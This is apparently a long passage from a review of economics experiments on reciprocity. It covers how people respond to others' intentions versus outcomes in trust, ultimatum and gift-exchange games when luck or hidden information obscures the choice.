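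Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's measure of kindness predicts this. When proposers can only take, they can leave the responder with anything from 0 to 1,000 yen, with a midpoint of 500. Taking 60% leaves the responder with 400, so its kindness is −100. When proposers can also give, the range is 0 to 2,000 and the midpoint is 1,000, so the same act has a kindness of −600. Falk and Fischbacher's intention factor doesn't change, because the proposer could have left the two with equal earnings in either version. The Hamburg results favoured Falk and Fischbacher's measure, so neither measure predicts how people judge alternatives in every game.

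The Osaka evidence is not strong, however. Responders destroyed money more often when the proposer could have given, but the reduction in proposers' earnings was not reliably larger. The difference disappeared when responders could destroy the proposer's own money for free. Then 28 of 41 retaliated when giving was impossible and 24 of 40 when it was possible, and the damage was similar after adjusting for how much the proposer had taken. Whether the proposer could have given may matter most when people have to pay to act on their anger. Drouvelis and colleagues also separately measured responders' dislike of being behind, and it did not predict how much responders reduced the proposer's earnings.

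### When luck changes the result

Outside the laboratory, people usually have only partial control over the results of their harmful and helpful acts. Experimenters can imitate this by letting the first mover choose and then letting chance alter the result. In the experiments below, second movers saw both the choice and the result, unlike those in experiments that hide the choice.

Charness and Levine tested this with a gift-exchange game played by 244 Californian students. In one version, a firm with $14 paid a wage of $4 or $8. The experimenter then flipped a coin in front of the worker to decide whether $2 moved from the firm to the worker or from the worker to the firm. After that, the worker could pay $1 to raise or lower the firm's earnings by $4.

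| Wage chosen | Coin | Earnings before the worker responds (firm / worker) | Workers who punished | Workers who rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Bad for worker | $12 / $2 | 42% | 2% |
| $4 | Good for worker | $8 / $6 | 40% | 2% |
| $8 | Bad for worker | $8 / $6 | 9% | 14% |
| $8 | Good for worker | $4 / $10 | 5% | 58% |

The middle two rows have identical earnings and differ only in the wage the firm chose, yet workers punished more than four times as often after the low wage. The size of the earnings gap made almost no difference. Workers who received the low wage punished at the same rate whether they trailed the firm by $10 or by $2.

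The payoff gap made a large difference to how often workers rewarded the firm. Workers who received the high wage rewarded the firm 58% of the time if the coin had left them $6 ahead and 14% of the time if it had left them $2 behind. In the bottom row, a reward raised the firm's payoff from $4 to $8 and lowered the worker's from $10 to $9, a change that someone who dislikes being ahead would want to make. No worker was ever ahead after a low wage, so the experiment does not show whether workers who were ahead would also have rewarded a firm that paid a low wage.

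In another version, the firm had $12 and the coin changed only the worker's pay. A worker with a high wage and bad luck still ended up with $6, but the firm had only $4, and 39% of these workers rewarded it. The wage and the coin were the same as in the third row of the table, so the difference between 39% and 14% suggests that workers took the firm's earnings into account. However, the two percentages come from only 31 and 22 responses, and the students in one version took part for course credit while those in the other had volunteered for paid research. In the journal version, *Intention and Stochastic Outcomes*, Charness and Levine (2007) describe the response to intentions as strong and the response to results as more modest.

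This design cannot show how people would respond to the gap if the firm had made no choice. Gago (2020), in *Reciprocity and Uncertainty*, added that comparison in an experiment with 186 students in Madrid. A dictator and a respondent divided 100 points. In one treatment, the dictator chose between a certain 50/50 split and a lottery with a five-in-six chance of 80/20 in the dictator's favour and a one-in-six chance of 50/50. In another, the dictator chose between a certain 80/20 split and a lottery with a five-in-six chance of 50/50 and a one-in-six chance of 80/20. In a third, the dictator made no choice and a die roll determined the split. Respondents could spend one point to add three points to the dictator's total or remove three from it.

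| What the dictator chose | Result (dictator / respondent) | Average points removed from the dictator |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery that favoured the dictator | 80 / 20 | 8.0 |
| Lottery that favoured the dictator | 50 / 50 | 4.7 |
| Lottery that favoured an equal split | 80 / 20 | 3.3 |
| Nothing (die decided) | 80 / 20 | 3.3 |
| Nothing (die decided) | 50 / 50 | 0.1 |

Respondents punished dictators who had tried to get ahead and failed, even though both ended up with equal payoffs. When a dictator had tried to be fair and failed, respondents removed no more points than when nobody had chosen. Gago concludes that people forgive accidents but still dislike the gap that an accident leaves. Respondents removed about 4.6 more points after an unkind choice, whether or not it succeeded, so the response to intent and the dislike of a gap seem to add together. If intentions only changed how much people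 minded a gap, as in the multiplied version of the earlier illustration, respondents would not have punished a dictator who ended up level with them.

The average deductions are small, since even 8 points is modest for someone with 80, and many respondents removed nothing. The dislike of the gap also depended on what else the die could have landed on. When the die could land on 80/20 or 55/45, respondents removed only about 1 point after 80/20, which was not reliably different from zero. The gap was still 60 points, so a fixed dislike of gaps should have led to the same deduction as before.

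Bartling and Fischbacher had earlier found that people do not punish a dictator who delegates the decision if the result turns out to be fair. Gago thinks this was because delegating was not clearly unkind. Respondents either did not know the odds of a fair result or could see that the dictator had turned down a worse option. The Madrid dictators, by contrast, gave up a guaranteed equal split for a lottery that was very likely to favour them.

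### Minding the gap or blaming the result

When a fair choice turns out badly, a second mover who punishes the person who made it may be trying to narrow the payoff gap, or may blame them for the outcome. People often blame others for bad luck. *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) compares a man who shoots to kill and misses with a man who means only to frighten someone and kills them by accident. In Massachusetts, the first can expect about five to ten years in prison and the second a life sentence.

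Their experiment separated the two explanations. One player divided $10 by choosing which of three dice to roll. The selfish die gave the roller all the money on four of its six faces, split it equally on one, and gave everything to the other player on the last. The fair die made an equal split most likely, and the generous die made it most likely that the other player got everything. Any die could produce any result, but the choice of die showed which result the roller wanted. The other player could raise or lower the roller's earnings by up to $9 at no cost. In a second condition, the roller had to use a single die with equal odds of all three results, and in a third, the roller chose the division directly. Each condition had 30 pairs.

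Compared with an equal split, a selfish result lowered the response by $4.29 when the roller had picked the die, but by only $2.17 when the roller had no choice of die. Cushman and colleagues attribute the $2.17 to a wish to even out earnings, and the remaining $2.12 to blame for a result over which the roller had some control. Picking the selfish die lowered the response by another $1.47. The three effects add up to $5.76, almost the same as the $5.77 drop when the roller had simply kept the money.

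We can divide Gago's results the same way, by comparing the effect of an unequal result when the dictator chose a lottery with its effect when a die decided everything.

| Reason for a harsher response | Cushman and colleagues | Gago |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal result that nobody chose | $2.17 | 3.2 points |
| Extra when the person had some control over the result | $2.12 | 0.1 points |
| Selfish choice | $1.47 | 4.6 points |

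Both experiments found payoff comparison, but only Cushman and colleagues found blame for bad luck. They let people punish for free, and someone who feels only slightly aggrieved at an unlucky result might subtract money if it costs nothing but not if they have to pay. Cushman and colleagues also used different people in each condition, so differences between the three groups of 30 could have affected the estimates, while Gago compared the same respondents across conditions. If people are kinder to bystanders, as Charness and Levine suspect, the single-die condition would also understate the wish to even out earnings and overstate blame.

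Cushman and colleagues found that people added about $2.50 more to the roller's earnings after a generous result than after an equal one, with no effect of the roller's choice or control. The generous result left the roller with nothing, so a wish to even out earnings can explain the whole increase. Cushman and colleagues suggest that punishment teaches people to change their behaviour, and nobody needs to change behaviour that already turns out well. The players would never meet again, so any attempt to teach the roller could only have been a habit from daily life.

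Judging people by results is a poor way to predict what they will do next, because results can come from luck. *To Punish or to Leave* (2015) uses this argument to predict that people will punish based on both results and intentions but choose future partners based on intentions alone.

### When results matter more than intentions

Dato and Friehe found that results mattered much more than intentions. The first mover chose the odds of two divisions, 14/10 or 10/18, and 288 second movers planned a response to each combination of choice and result. These are the average changes they made to the first mover's points, worked out from the regression estimates:

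| First mover made more likely | Result 14 / 10 | Result 10 / 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 / 10 (unkind) | −3.8 | −0.8 |
| 10 / 18 (kind) | −2.6 | +0.8 |

Averaged over the table, a better result for the second mover earned the first mover 3.2 more points, while a kinder choice earned only 1.3 more. A kind choice earned slightly more when the result was good than when it was bad. Dato and Friehe suggest that second movers look for a reason not to pay, and that either an unkind choice or a poor result gives them one. Only 2% of second movers responded to the choice alone, while 29% responded to the result alone and 45% to both. Drawing people's attention to what was socially appropriate made no significant difference.

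Dato and Friehe point out that in Charness and Levine's game, the worst result of a high wage was the same as the best result of a low one, so the firm's choice mattered a great deal. In Dato and Friehe's own game, the first mover could only shift the odds. The effect of the first mover's choice on the second mover's expected payoff can be calculated for each experiment with visible luck. In Dato and Friehe's, the second mover could expect 11.6 points after the unkind choice and 16.4 after the kind one, a difference of 4.8, but the result made a difference of 8.

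| Experiment | Effect of the choice on the second mover's expected earnings | Effect of luck on their earnings | Which had the larger effect on responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charness and Levine | $4 | $4 | Choice |
| Gago | 25 points | 30 points | Choice |
| Dato and Friehe | 4.8 points | 8 points | Result |
| Cushman and colleagues | $2.50 | $5 | Result |

The figures for Cushman and colleagues assume that the fair die favoured its main result as strongly as the selfish die did. Intentions mattered more where the choice affected payoffs nearly as much as luck did, and results mattered more where the choice had a much smaller effect. The four experiments also differ in other ways, so they cannot prove that the relative size of these effects explains the pattern. It would explain only part of Dato and Friehe's result. Per point at stake, second movers responded by about 0.28 points to the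 choice and 0.40 to the result, a much smaller difference than 1.3 against 3.2 without that adjustment.

Their second movers also had to change the first mover's earnings, either by spending 1, 2 or 3 points on punishment or by transferring 2, 4 or 6 points. The cheapest option was to spend 1 point to reduce the first mover's earnings by 3, and more than 85% of those who never varied their response chose it. A purely selfish person would therefore have looked mildly hostile in all four cases.

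Having to respond also makes a slight dislike of being ahead look much stronger. After a 10/18 result, a second mover in Dato and Friehe's game could choose 7/17 or 12/16, among other divisions, but could not keep 10/18. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, where β measures dislike of being ahead, anyone with a β above 0.17 prefers 12/16 to 7/17. In the original moonlighting game, the second mover could keep 10/18, and only someone with a β above 0.5 would give any of it up. This may be why Falk and colleagues found almost no difference between responses to 14/10 and 10/18 when dice chose them, while Dato and Friehe found a difference of 3.2 points between the same two. It does not explain why results outweighed intentions, because being unable to keep 10/18 also made it cheaper to repay a kind choice.

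The 3.2 points could reflect payoff comparison, blame and credit for results, or both. Dato and Friehe had no condition in which chance alone picked the division, so their experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They found that a model in which people care about earnings gaps fitted the responses much better than a measure of which responses people considered appropriate. That favours payoff comparison, but a person who rewards good results and punishes bad ones would also have narrowed the gap in every case, because the second mover was always behind after the bad result and ahead after the good one. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could let dice choose between 14/10 and 10/18 and keep the same six responses. If second movers still changed the first mover's earnings by about 3 points more after one result than the other, blame and credit would explain little of the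 difference.

*Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity* (Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen, 2013) found no sign that intentions mattered, which surprised the researchers. In its game, the recipient of a dictator's gift became the dictator in the next round. Recipients responded strongly to how generous the gift had been, but they were just as generous or mean to someone who had not been involved as they were to the original dictator. Someone who wanted to repay a particular person would treat the two differently, so the recipients may have been copying the treatment they received or passing on their good or bad luck.

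Dictator games are also bad at detecting resentment. In the moonlighting game, second movers have to pay to punish, so punishment distinguishes an angry player from a selfish one. A dictator who has received a stingy gift can retaliate by giving little in return, but a selfish dictator would also give little, to keep more money.

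## What do people do when they see the outcome but not the intention?

When people can see what happened to them but not what the other person intended, they retaliate much less and repay kindness somewhat less. Their remaining responses depend more on the money than they would if the intention were clear. In an ultimatum game where a lottery replaced half the offers, responders lost about four-fifths of the extra toughness they showed towards deliberate offers. In a trust game where chance reversed one first move in four, second movers lost less than a third of the extra generosity they showed towards people who had definitely trusted them.

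Charness and Levine's workers and Gago's respondents always knew what the other person had chosen, even when luck changed the result. Hiding the choice tests more directly whether payoff comparison replaces reciprocity as the main motive when people know less about the other person's intent.

### A gift that may have shrunk on the way

Chan and Wolk (2023), in *Reciprocity with stochastic loss*, hid the first mover's choice from the second mover in a gift-exchange game that 234 pairs played online. Each player began with 5 points, worth 30 cents each, and the first mover sent some of them to the second mover. Half the time, one point was lost on the way, and the experimenters tripled whatever arrived. The second mover then decided how many of their own 5 points to send back, and the experimenters tripled those too.

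| What the second mover saw | Second movers | Average points returned |
|---|---|---|
| Amount received, and whether a point had vanished | 92 | 3.24 |
| Amount sent only | 79 | 3.10 |
| Amount received only | 63 | 2.67 |

Second movers who saw only the amount they received were the least generous. For the same amount received, they returned 0.54 to 0.59 points less than people who also knew whether a point had been lost. Hiding the first mover's choice therefore lowered returns about as much as receiving one point less, which lowered them by about 0.5 points.

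Payoff comparison predicts almost no difference between the groups. If the first mover sends s points and r arrive, the second mover can equalise earnings by returning (3r + s)/4, which averages about 3.0 points in all three groups. Second movers with full information returned a little more than that, and those who saw only what arrived returned a little less. Chan and Wolk caution that their design cannot separate reciprocity from inequity aversion (a dislike of unequal earnings), because both motives lead people to return more after a larger gift. But inequity aversion can hardly explain why people in nearly the same financial position returned different amounts depending on what they knew about the first mover's choice.

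The direction of the effect is odd because a second mover who receives 3 points knows that the first mover sent either 3 or 4, so the uncertainty can only make the first mover look kinder. Second movers who weighed both possibilities should have returned at least as much as those who knew that the first mover had sent exactly 3, but the uncertain second movers returned about half a point less. Chan and Wolk suggest that some of them used the uncertainty as an excuse to keep more. But telling themselves that no point had vanished would only have put them in the same position as people who knew that none had. Perhaps it mattered more that the first mover could not tell whether a second mover was selfish or mistaken.

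People who knew the intention still responded to the outcome. For the same amount sent, second movers with full information returned about 0.5 points less for each point lost, although this estimate is imprecise. Someone who wanted equal earnings would have returned 0.75 points less per point lost.

Chan and Wolk collected the data for the middle row of the table at least a year after most of the rest, from a younger group with more women, though adjusting for this changed little. A bigger worry is that only 129 of the 468 players correctly answered a practice question that asked them to calculate earnings. When Chan and Wolk looked only at second movers who had answered both practice questions correctly, the estimated differences grew, but some were no longer statistically reliable because so few people were left.

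### An act of trust that may have been an accident

Cox and Deck (2006), in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*, used a trust game. The first mover could end the game with $10 each or trust the second mover to divide $40. The second mover could then give the first mover $15 and keep $25, or keep all $40. In the new version, 120 students played knowing that each first move had a 25% chance of being reversed. Each first mover secretly picked a number from 1 to 4, and if the experimenter drew that number from a bingo cage, the computer switched the move. Second movers never learned which number the first mover had picked.

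Cox and Deck compared this game with the ordinary one, with a version in which a coin flip decided the first move, and with a dictator game that offered the same two divisions.

| Why the second mover had $40 to divide | Second movers | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| The first mover chose to trust | 33 | 64% |
| The first mover probably chose to trust | 20 | 55% |
| A coin flip, or the rules of a dictator game | 44 | 34% |

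People who care only about how much each person earns should make the same choice in every row, so payoff comparison and plain generosity can account for the 34%. The other 30 percentage points in the top row are a response to trust, and about 21 of those points remained when the trust was uncertain.

Cox and Deck conclude that second movers gave first movers the benefit of the doubt, but the data fit equally well with second movers simply weighing the odds that the trust was real. About half of first movers trust in the ordinary game, so a second mover who expected the same here would have put the chance that the trust was real at 75%. Only 20 of the 59 first movers chose to trust, which makes the true chance about 61%. If cooperation rises in proportion to that chance, from 34% when the trust is certainly not real to 64% when it certainly is, it should be between 52% and 56% here. The observed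 rate was 55%. With 20 second movers, the experiment cannot distinguish weighing the odds from giving full benefit of the doubt, and even the difference between 55% and 34% is only borderline significant.

First movers' rate of trusting fell from 50% to 34%, apparently because they expected second movers to treat an uncertain act of trust as no trust. Far fewer pairs therefore reached the cooperative result, although second movers were nearly as willing to cooperate as before. Chan and Wolk describe a related experiment by Toussaert, in which a computer sometimes replaced the first mover's decision and the second mover did not know how likely this was. Trust and repayment were rarer when the computer was more likely to intervene.

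In all these games, the rules hid the first mover's choice. In an experiment by Friehe and Utikal, also described by Chan and Wolk, first movers could try to hide it themselves. They chose between odds that favoured themselves and odds that favoured their partner, and second movers punished more heavily when they found that the first mover had tried to hide the choice.

### A mean offer that may have come from a lottery

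In *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game* (Inaba, Inoue and colleagues, 2018), uncertain harm had a much weaker effect than uncertain trust. In each game, 121 students at Hokkaido University divided 1,000 yen (about $8.50). They played a dictator game, then a standard ultimatum game, then one in which a lottery made every offer, and finally one in which a lottery replaced half of the students' offers. Students knew this when they made their offers in the last game, but responders could not tell whether an offer came from a student or the lottery. Everyone played both roles, and responders named the smallest offer they would accept.

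| Game | Average amount offered (yen) | Average smallest acceptable offer (yen) | Responders who would refuse 200 yen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 271 | – | – |
| Standard ultimatum game | 403 | 264 | 57% |
| Lottery replaces half the offers | 355 | 182 | 32% |
| Lottery makes every offer | – | 163 | 26% |

In the ultimatum games, the smallest amount responders would accept rose by 101 yen, from 163 to 264, when they knew a person had chosen the offer. It rose by only 19 yen when there was an even chance that a lottery had replaced the offer. Responders who cared only about the payoff gap would have named the same amount each time, because an offer of 200 yen always left them 600 yen behind.

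If responders had only weighed the odds, about half of the 101 yen should have remained. They may have reasoned that few people would choose to offer so little, so a very low offer was more likely to have come from the lottery. The order of the games may also have contributed. Inaba and colleagues always ran them in the same order, because each set of instructions built on the last, and some students may have become more tolerant with practice. The drop was also larger among students who did worse on a short test designed to catch quick, intuitive mistakes (111 yen) than among those who got every question right (46 yen). Inaba and colleagues take this as a sign that refusing a deliberately low offer is partly an impulse, which more reflective people hold back even when the intention is clear.

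When their intent was unclear, proposers gave 48 yen less than in the standard game, though still 84 yen more than as dictators. The students who lowered their offers most were not the ones who expected responders to become most forgiving, or who had become most forgiving themselves. Inaba and colleagues conclude that proposers felt less need to be generous and weren't calculating that responders would be more forgiving. The evidence for this is weak, since the students earned nothing for accurate predictions and may have given them little thought.

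### Bargaining over a hidden sum

Experimenters can also hide the size of the sum in an ultimatum game, which hides both the intention and the payoff gap. Responders can still guess, and in one such version, the offer game, they estimated quite accurately how much the proposer was keeping. According to Galvan and Sanfey's *Reciprocity in ambiguous situations* (2024), responders believed that many of these offers were unfair but still accepted them much more often than in the standard game. People seem to be less bothered by a gap they only suspect than by one they can see. In *Information in Ultimatum Games*, Croson (1996) varied whether responders knew the amount of money offered, their share of the total or both. Those who knew only the amount received lower offers and accepted them. Players who know only their own payoffs show even less concern for others. In a 1998 experiment by Kevin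 McCabe, Stephen Rassenti and Vernon Smith, cited by Cox and Deck, such players behaved much as theory predicts for purely selfish people.

Proposers seem to understand this. In Klempt and Pull (2009), *Generosity, Greed and Gambling*, the sum was €8 with a probability of one-third and €20 with a probability of two-thirds, and only the proposer knew which. Proposers offered on average 43% of the smaller sum and 33% of the larger. Of 32 proposers, 13 asked for a markedly bigger share of the €20 than of the €8, compared with 4 of 32 in a dictator game, where nobody could refuse. The median offer from the larger sum was €7, the most a proposer could offer without revealing that the sum was €20. Only one of the 32 responders refused.

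To separate the effect of a hidden intention from that of a hidden gap, an experimenter has to vary what the proposer knows while keeping the responder's information the same. Huang, Kessler and Niederle (2023), in *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, did this with 374 people who traded as buyers and sellers for 30 rounds, with a random partner each time. The good was worth 70 or 90 to the buyer and cost the seller 10 or 30 to supply. The buyer named a price, and the seller could accept it or refuse, which left both with nothing. Everyone knew their own figure, but whether they also knew the other person's depended on their group. The table covers the last ten rounds. The gap is the buyer's share of the total gain minus the seller's, in percentage points, and counts as zero when the seller refused or earned at least as much as the buyer.

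| Who knew both figures | Average gap | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10.2 | 11.8% |
| Seller only | 20.1 | 11.1% |
| Buyer only | 20.6 | 10.6% |
| Neither | 25.0 | 13.9% |

Sellers refused offers about equally often in every group, although they got worse deals when someone lacked information. When sellers could not see the buyer's value, buyers for whom the good was worth 90 offered about the same as buyers for whom it was worth 70. Sellers overestimated how often low prices came from buyers with the lower value, who had less to share, even though Huang and colleagues paid sellers for accurate guesses.

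The last two rows of the table isolate the effect of intention. Sellers in both groups had the same information about the gap, because they knew their own cost but not the buyer's value. The only difference was whether the buyer knew the seller's cost. Suppose a seller with a cost of 30 is offered 45 and would earn 15. A buyer who knows the cost has chosen to leave the seller with 15, but one who doesn't may have thought the seller would earn 35. Sellers with the higher cost were 14 percentage points more likely to accept a given price when the buyer did not know their cost. Among all sellers, the difference was 7 points. Sellers were apparently willing to forgive a poor offer when the buyer might have believed it was fair.

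In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996) had players divide chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. A proposer who did not know this could divide the chips equally and still offer a very unequal split of the money. Responders refused unequal money splits significantly more often when the proposer had made them knowingly than when they were clearly unintended. Relative earnings also affected refusals, so both reciprocity and payoff comparison influenced responders in the same game.

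### Guessing how much someone trusted you

Trustees have a similar problem when they do not know how much the investor started with. Sending 5 out of 5 shows complete trust, while sending 5 out of 20 shows little. Galvan and Sanfey hid the starting sum, or endowment, to see what trustees would assume. In their game, the experimenters quadrupled whatever the investor sent.

They first needed to know how each trustee behaved when nothing was hidden. If the investor starts with E and sends I, the pair hold E + 3I altogether, and the investor still has E − I. Galvan and Sanfey suppose that each trustee has a view of the share Δ of all this money that the investor ought to end up with. The trustee then returns

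R = Δ(E + 3I) − (E − I)

or nothing if the result is negative. A trustee with a Δ of 0.5 wants equal earnings, and one with a Δ of 0 keeps everything. Once the researchers have estimated Δ from the games with a visible endowment, they can turn the equation round and work out which endowment the trustee must have had in mind:

E = (I + 3IΔ − R) / (1 − Δ)

The paper's printed formula lacks the first I, probably because of a misprint, since without it the formula gives the wrong endowment in simple cases. Suppose an investor sends 5, so the trustee holds 20, and the trustee wants equal earnings. The investor could have started with 5, 10 or 20.

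| Endowment the trustee assumes | What the investor would have kept | Amount the trustee returns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 15 | 2.5 |

A trustee who returns 7.5 has therefore assumed an endowment of 10. The trustee could have kept 5 more by assuming 20 instead, and nobody could have proved that the assumption was insincere.

Galvan and Sanfey analysed data from 34 people, mostly students, who played as trustees in a brain scanner in Nijmegen. The trustees first played 40 rounds in which they saw each investor's endowment, and most investors sent half of it. In the next 80 rounds, they saw three possible endowments and did not know which was real. Galvan and Sanfey expected trustees to differ in how they judged the investor's trust. Some might assume the greatest possible trust, some the least, and some the amount typical of the investors they had already met.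 Others might treat a large investment as a sign of trust whatever the endowment.

Most trustees seem to have guessed honestly how much the investor had trusted them, even though assuming the least trust would have been the most profitable. The choices of 71% best fitted the assumption of typical trust, and those of 23% best fitted the assumption of the least trust. On average, trustees returned about the same share of the money as they did to investors who had visibly shown medium trust, which was 10 percentage points more than they returned after low trust and 13 less than after high trust.

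However, the study is weak evidence for how common each assumption is. A model that let people follow different strategies did not fit significantly better than one in which everybody assumed typical trust. Galvan and Sanfey calculated afterwards that they had only a 36% chance of detecting the difference they were looking for, so the two types of trustee may be real or may be noise. The researchers also used fictitious investors with programmed choices, and excluded four people who said they did not believe the set-up. Everyone had just seen 40 investors, most of whom sent half, so they had an obvious answer. Outside the laboratory, people may have no such sample, or their sample may come from people who treated them badly.

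Hiding the endowment also does not show which motive leads people to repay. An investor who sent 5 out of 20 showed less trust than one who sent 5 out of 10, but also has more money left. People would return less to the first investor whether they wanted to repay trust or to equalize earnings. The formula itself is a rule for dividing money, in which trust matters only because it affects how much the investor has left.

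### Equal earnings or the expected amount

van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated the motives by hiding a fact from the investor instead of the trustee. Investors had 10 tokens each and believed that the experimenters would quadruple whatever they sent. In a quarter of rounds, the experimenters only doubled it, and in another quarter they multiplied it by six. The trustee knew the true multiplier and knew that the investor did not. These are the amounts that different kinds of trustee would return to an investor who sent all 10 tokens:

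| True multiplier | Trustee holds | Equalises earnings | Meets the investor's expectations | Follows whichever is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The middle row is an ordinary trust game, in which all three rules lead to the same choice. Van Baar and colleagues sorted 57 trustees by how they behaved across all three multipliers: 24 equalised earnings, 5 met expectations, 21 followed whichever rule cost them less at the time, and 7 kept most of the money.

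A trustee might meet the investor's expectations to avoid feeling guilty rather than to reciprocate. But a reciprocator who judged the investor by the intended gift would behave in much the same way. The investor meant to give four tokens for each one sent, and a lucky or unlucky multiplier does not make that any more or less kind. Only 5 trustees consistently acted as if the intended gift was what counted. The 24 who equalised earnings, about two-fifths of trustees, did so even when it meant returning more than the investor expected. For them, the actual division of money mattered more than what the investor intended.

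The 21 trustees who switched between rules are harder to classify. They always followed whichever defensible rule cost them less. They shared the money equally when the multiplier was low, so an experimenter using only a low multiplier would have counted 45 of the 57 as payoff equalisers.

Van Baar, Klaassen and colleagues (2020) found a broadly similar mixture in two new samples, which they report in *Stable distribution of reciprocity motives in a population*. They summarise the earlier result as roughly 40% equalisers, 40% opportunists, 10% who met expectations and 10% who were greedy. The 94 people in one new sample played twice, with different multipliers, and 74 of them followed the same rule both times. In the other sample, the researchers kept the true multiplier at four and varied what the investor believed it was, which drew attention to the investor's expectations. Slightly more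 people then met expectations, but equalisers were about as common as before. The participants' own explanations mostly matched the rules that the researchers had inferred from their choices.

### Why doubt reduces retaliation more than repayment

Games with an uncertain first move show how much of each response remains when people can't be sure what the other person chose. The part of a response that also occurs when chance decides everything may come from payoff comparison or, for repayment, from generosity.

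| Response | Chance that a first move was the person's own choice | Effect of intention that survived the doubt | Share of the response that also occurs without any intention: clear intent | Same share: doubtful intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing low offers (Inaba and colleagues) | 50% | 19% | 62% | 90% |
| Repaying trust (Cox and Deck) | 75% | 71% | 54% | 62% |

The difference between the games is smaller than it looks, because people had more doubt about intent in the ultimatum game. But weighing the odds that the outcome was intended would explain the whole fall in repayment and only part of the fall in refusals. In both games, people who were unsure of the intent acted more like people who knew that nobody had chosen the outcome than like people who knew that someone had, as expected from the additive illustration.

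Saving money cannot by itself explain why doubt affects refusals more than it affects repayment of trust, because refusing an offer and repaying trust both cost money. But the selfish choice has different consequences in the two games. A responder who accepts an offer when the proposer's intent is unclear keeps the money and harms nobody. If the proposer was mean, the responder has only missed a chance to punish. Refusing costs the responder money and may also take money from a proposer who was being fair. Both self-interest and the wish not to wrong anyone therefore favour acceptance.

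A trustee who keeps everything in a trust game gains, but if the investor did show trust, the trustee has cheated someone who relied on them and cannot retaliate. Galvan and Sanfey similarly argue that uncertainty makes refusing a possibly unfair offer less attractive but barely weakens the reasons for repaying trust, because most trustees had no good reason to think the investor distrusted them.

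People's expectations of strangers may also matter. Suppose that 80% of first movers choose kindly and that chance reverses a quarter of all choices. The probability that the first mover intended the result is then only 43% when it is bad and 92% when it is good. Someone with these expectations would forgive most harms and repay most kindnesses without looking for excuses or worrying about wronging anyone. This cannot explain Cox and Deck's result, since only a third of their first movers chose to trust, but it could explain why the Hokkaido students were so forgiving of very low offers.

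People do not always repay as much when intent is unclear. Chan and Wolk's second movers returned about a sixth less when they could not see what the first mover had sent, even though the only thing that could have been hidden from them was a lost point. Galvan and Sanfey call their own result somewhat anomalous, because many other researchers have found that people are less generous when a situation is ambiguous. *Plausible Deniability and Cooperation in Trust Games* describes second movers who usually cooperated but were tempted to defect when the first mover did not know that they understood how their choice would affect the first mover's payoff.

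## How do people answer kindness that may be self-serving?

People repay help a little less often when the helper also stood to gain from it, but they repay it far more often than they give the same money to someone who has done nothing for them. In the largest experiment, 59% of second movers were generous to a person who had certainly lost money by helping them, 51% to a person who might have helped for profit, and 20% to a stranger who had made no choice. In several smaller experiments, a possible profit made no difference to repayment.

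A colleague who covers your shift the week before asking for a favour may be kind or may be planning ahead. You know that they chose to help and what the help was worth to you, but not why they did it. Someone who only compares earnings doesn't need to know why, so if doubt about the motive changes what people do, it must work through reciprocity.

### Partial credit for mixed motives

In *Positive reciprocity when motives are ambiguous*, Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich (2025) propose a model in which people can see an act as partly caring and partly calculated. Older models of reciprocity leave little room for this. In Rabin's model, for instance, anyone who gains by helping deserves no repayment.

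The model starts from what each player expects the other to do. It compares a player's action with each alternative that would have changed the other person's earnings, and scores the comparison:

| Compared with the alternative, the action | Actor ends up better off | Actor ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the other person | 1 − θ | +1 |
| Hurts the other person | −1 + θ | −1 |

If there are several alternatives, the player's score is the average. A player who cannot affect the other's earnings scores 0.

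Each person judging an act has their own discount θ, between 0 and 1. Someone with a θ of 0 gives full credit for all help, and someone with a θ of 1 gives no credit for help that also benefited the helper. The same θ reduces blame for harm that benefits the actor, because the actor may have wanted only the benefit. If the actor neither gains nor loses, help is still discounted, but harm gets the full −1.

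A player's utility is then

v = own earnings + λ × (other's earnings) × (own score) × (other's score)

where λ is how much the player cares about reciprocity. If both scores are positive, the player gets satisfaction from the other person's earnings. If the other person was kind and the player is mean in return, the product is negative and the player feels worse.

### Giving up 35 or 70

Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich apply the model to what they call handoff games. In one version, the first mover can take 35 cents and leave the second mover with nothing, or hand control to the second mover, who then divides 70 cents by either giving the first mover 50 and keeping 20, or keeping 50 and giving 20. The other version is identical except that the first mover gives up 70 cents instead of 35.

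Suppose both players expect a handoff and a generous split. A first mover who gives up 35 and ends with 50 has helped both players and scores 1 − θ. One who gives up 70 and ends with 50 has lost money for the second mover's sake and scores +1, because no selfish person would have done that.

Call the first mover's score M. A generous second mover has a utility of 20 + 50λM. A miserly one has 50 − 20λ(1 − θ)M, because keeping the larger share hurts the first mover but pays the second mover. Generosity is the better choice if λM is at least 30/(70 − 20θ), which gives these thresholds:

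| Discount θ | λ needed when the first mover gave up 70 | λ needed when the first mover gave up 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | Never generous |

Anyone with a θ above zero needs a stronger taste for reciprocity to repay the 35 than to repay the 70. The threshold also rises slightly in the middle column, because a sceptic who excuses other people's greed also excuses their own.

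To measure generosity unrelated to repayment, Müller-Trede and Rottenstreich added a dictator game with the same two divisions. The recipient makes no choice, so their score is 0, and the model predicts that the dictator keeps 50. Some dictators will still give away 50, out of altruism or a wish not to look mean, and the same motives presumably affect choices in the handoff games. Subtracting the dictators' rate of giving from the rate in the handoff games leaves the response to the handoff.

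The dictator game is also a baseline for payoff comparison. In all three games the second mover chooses between 50/20 and 20/50, so a person who cares only about final earnings should make the same choice each time. Inequity aversion cannot explain why anyone is generous here, because the generous choice costs the second mover 30 cents and leaves them 30 cents behind instead of 30 cents ahead. Generosity also does not increase the total, which is always 70 cents.

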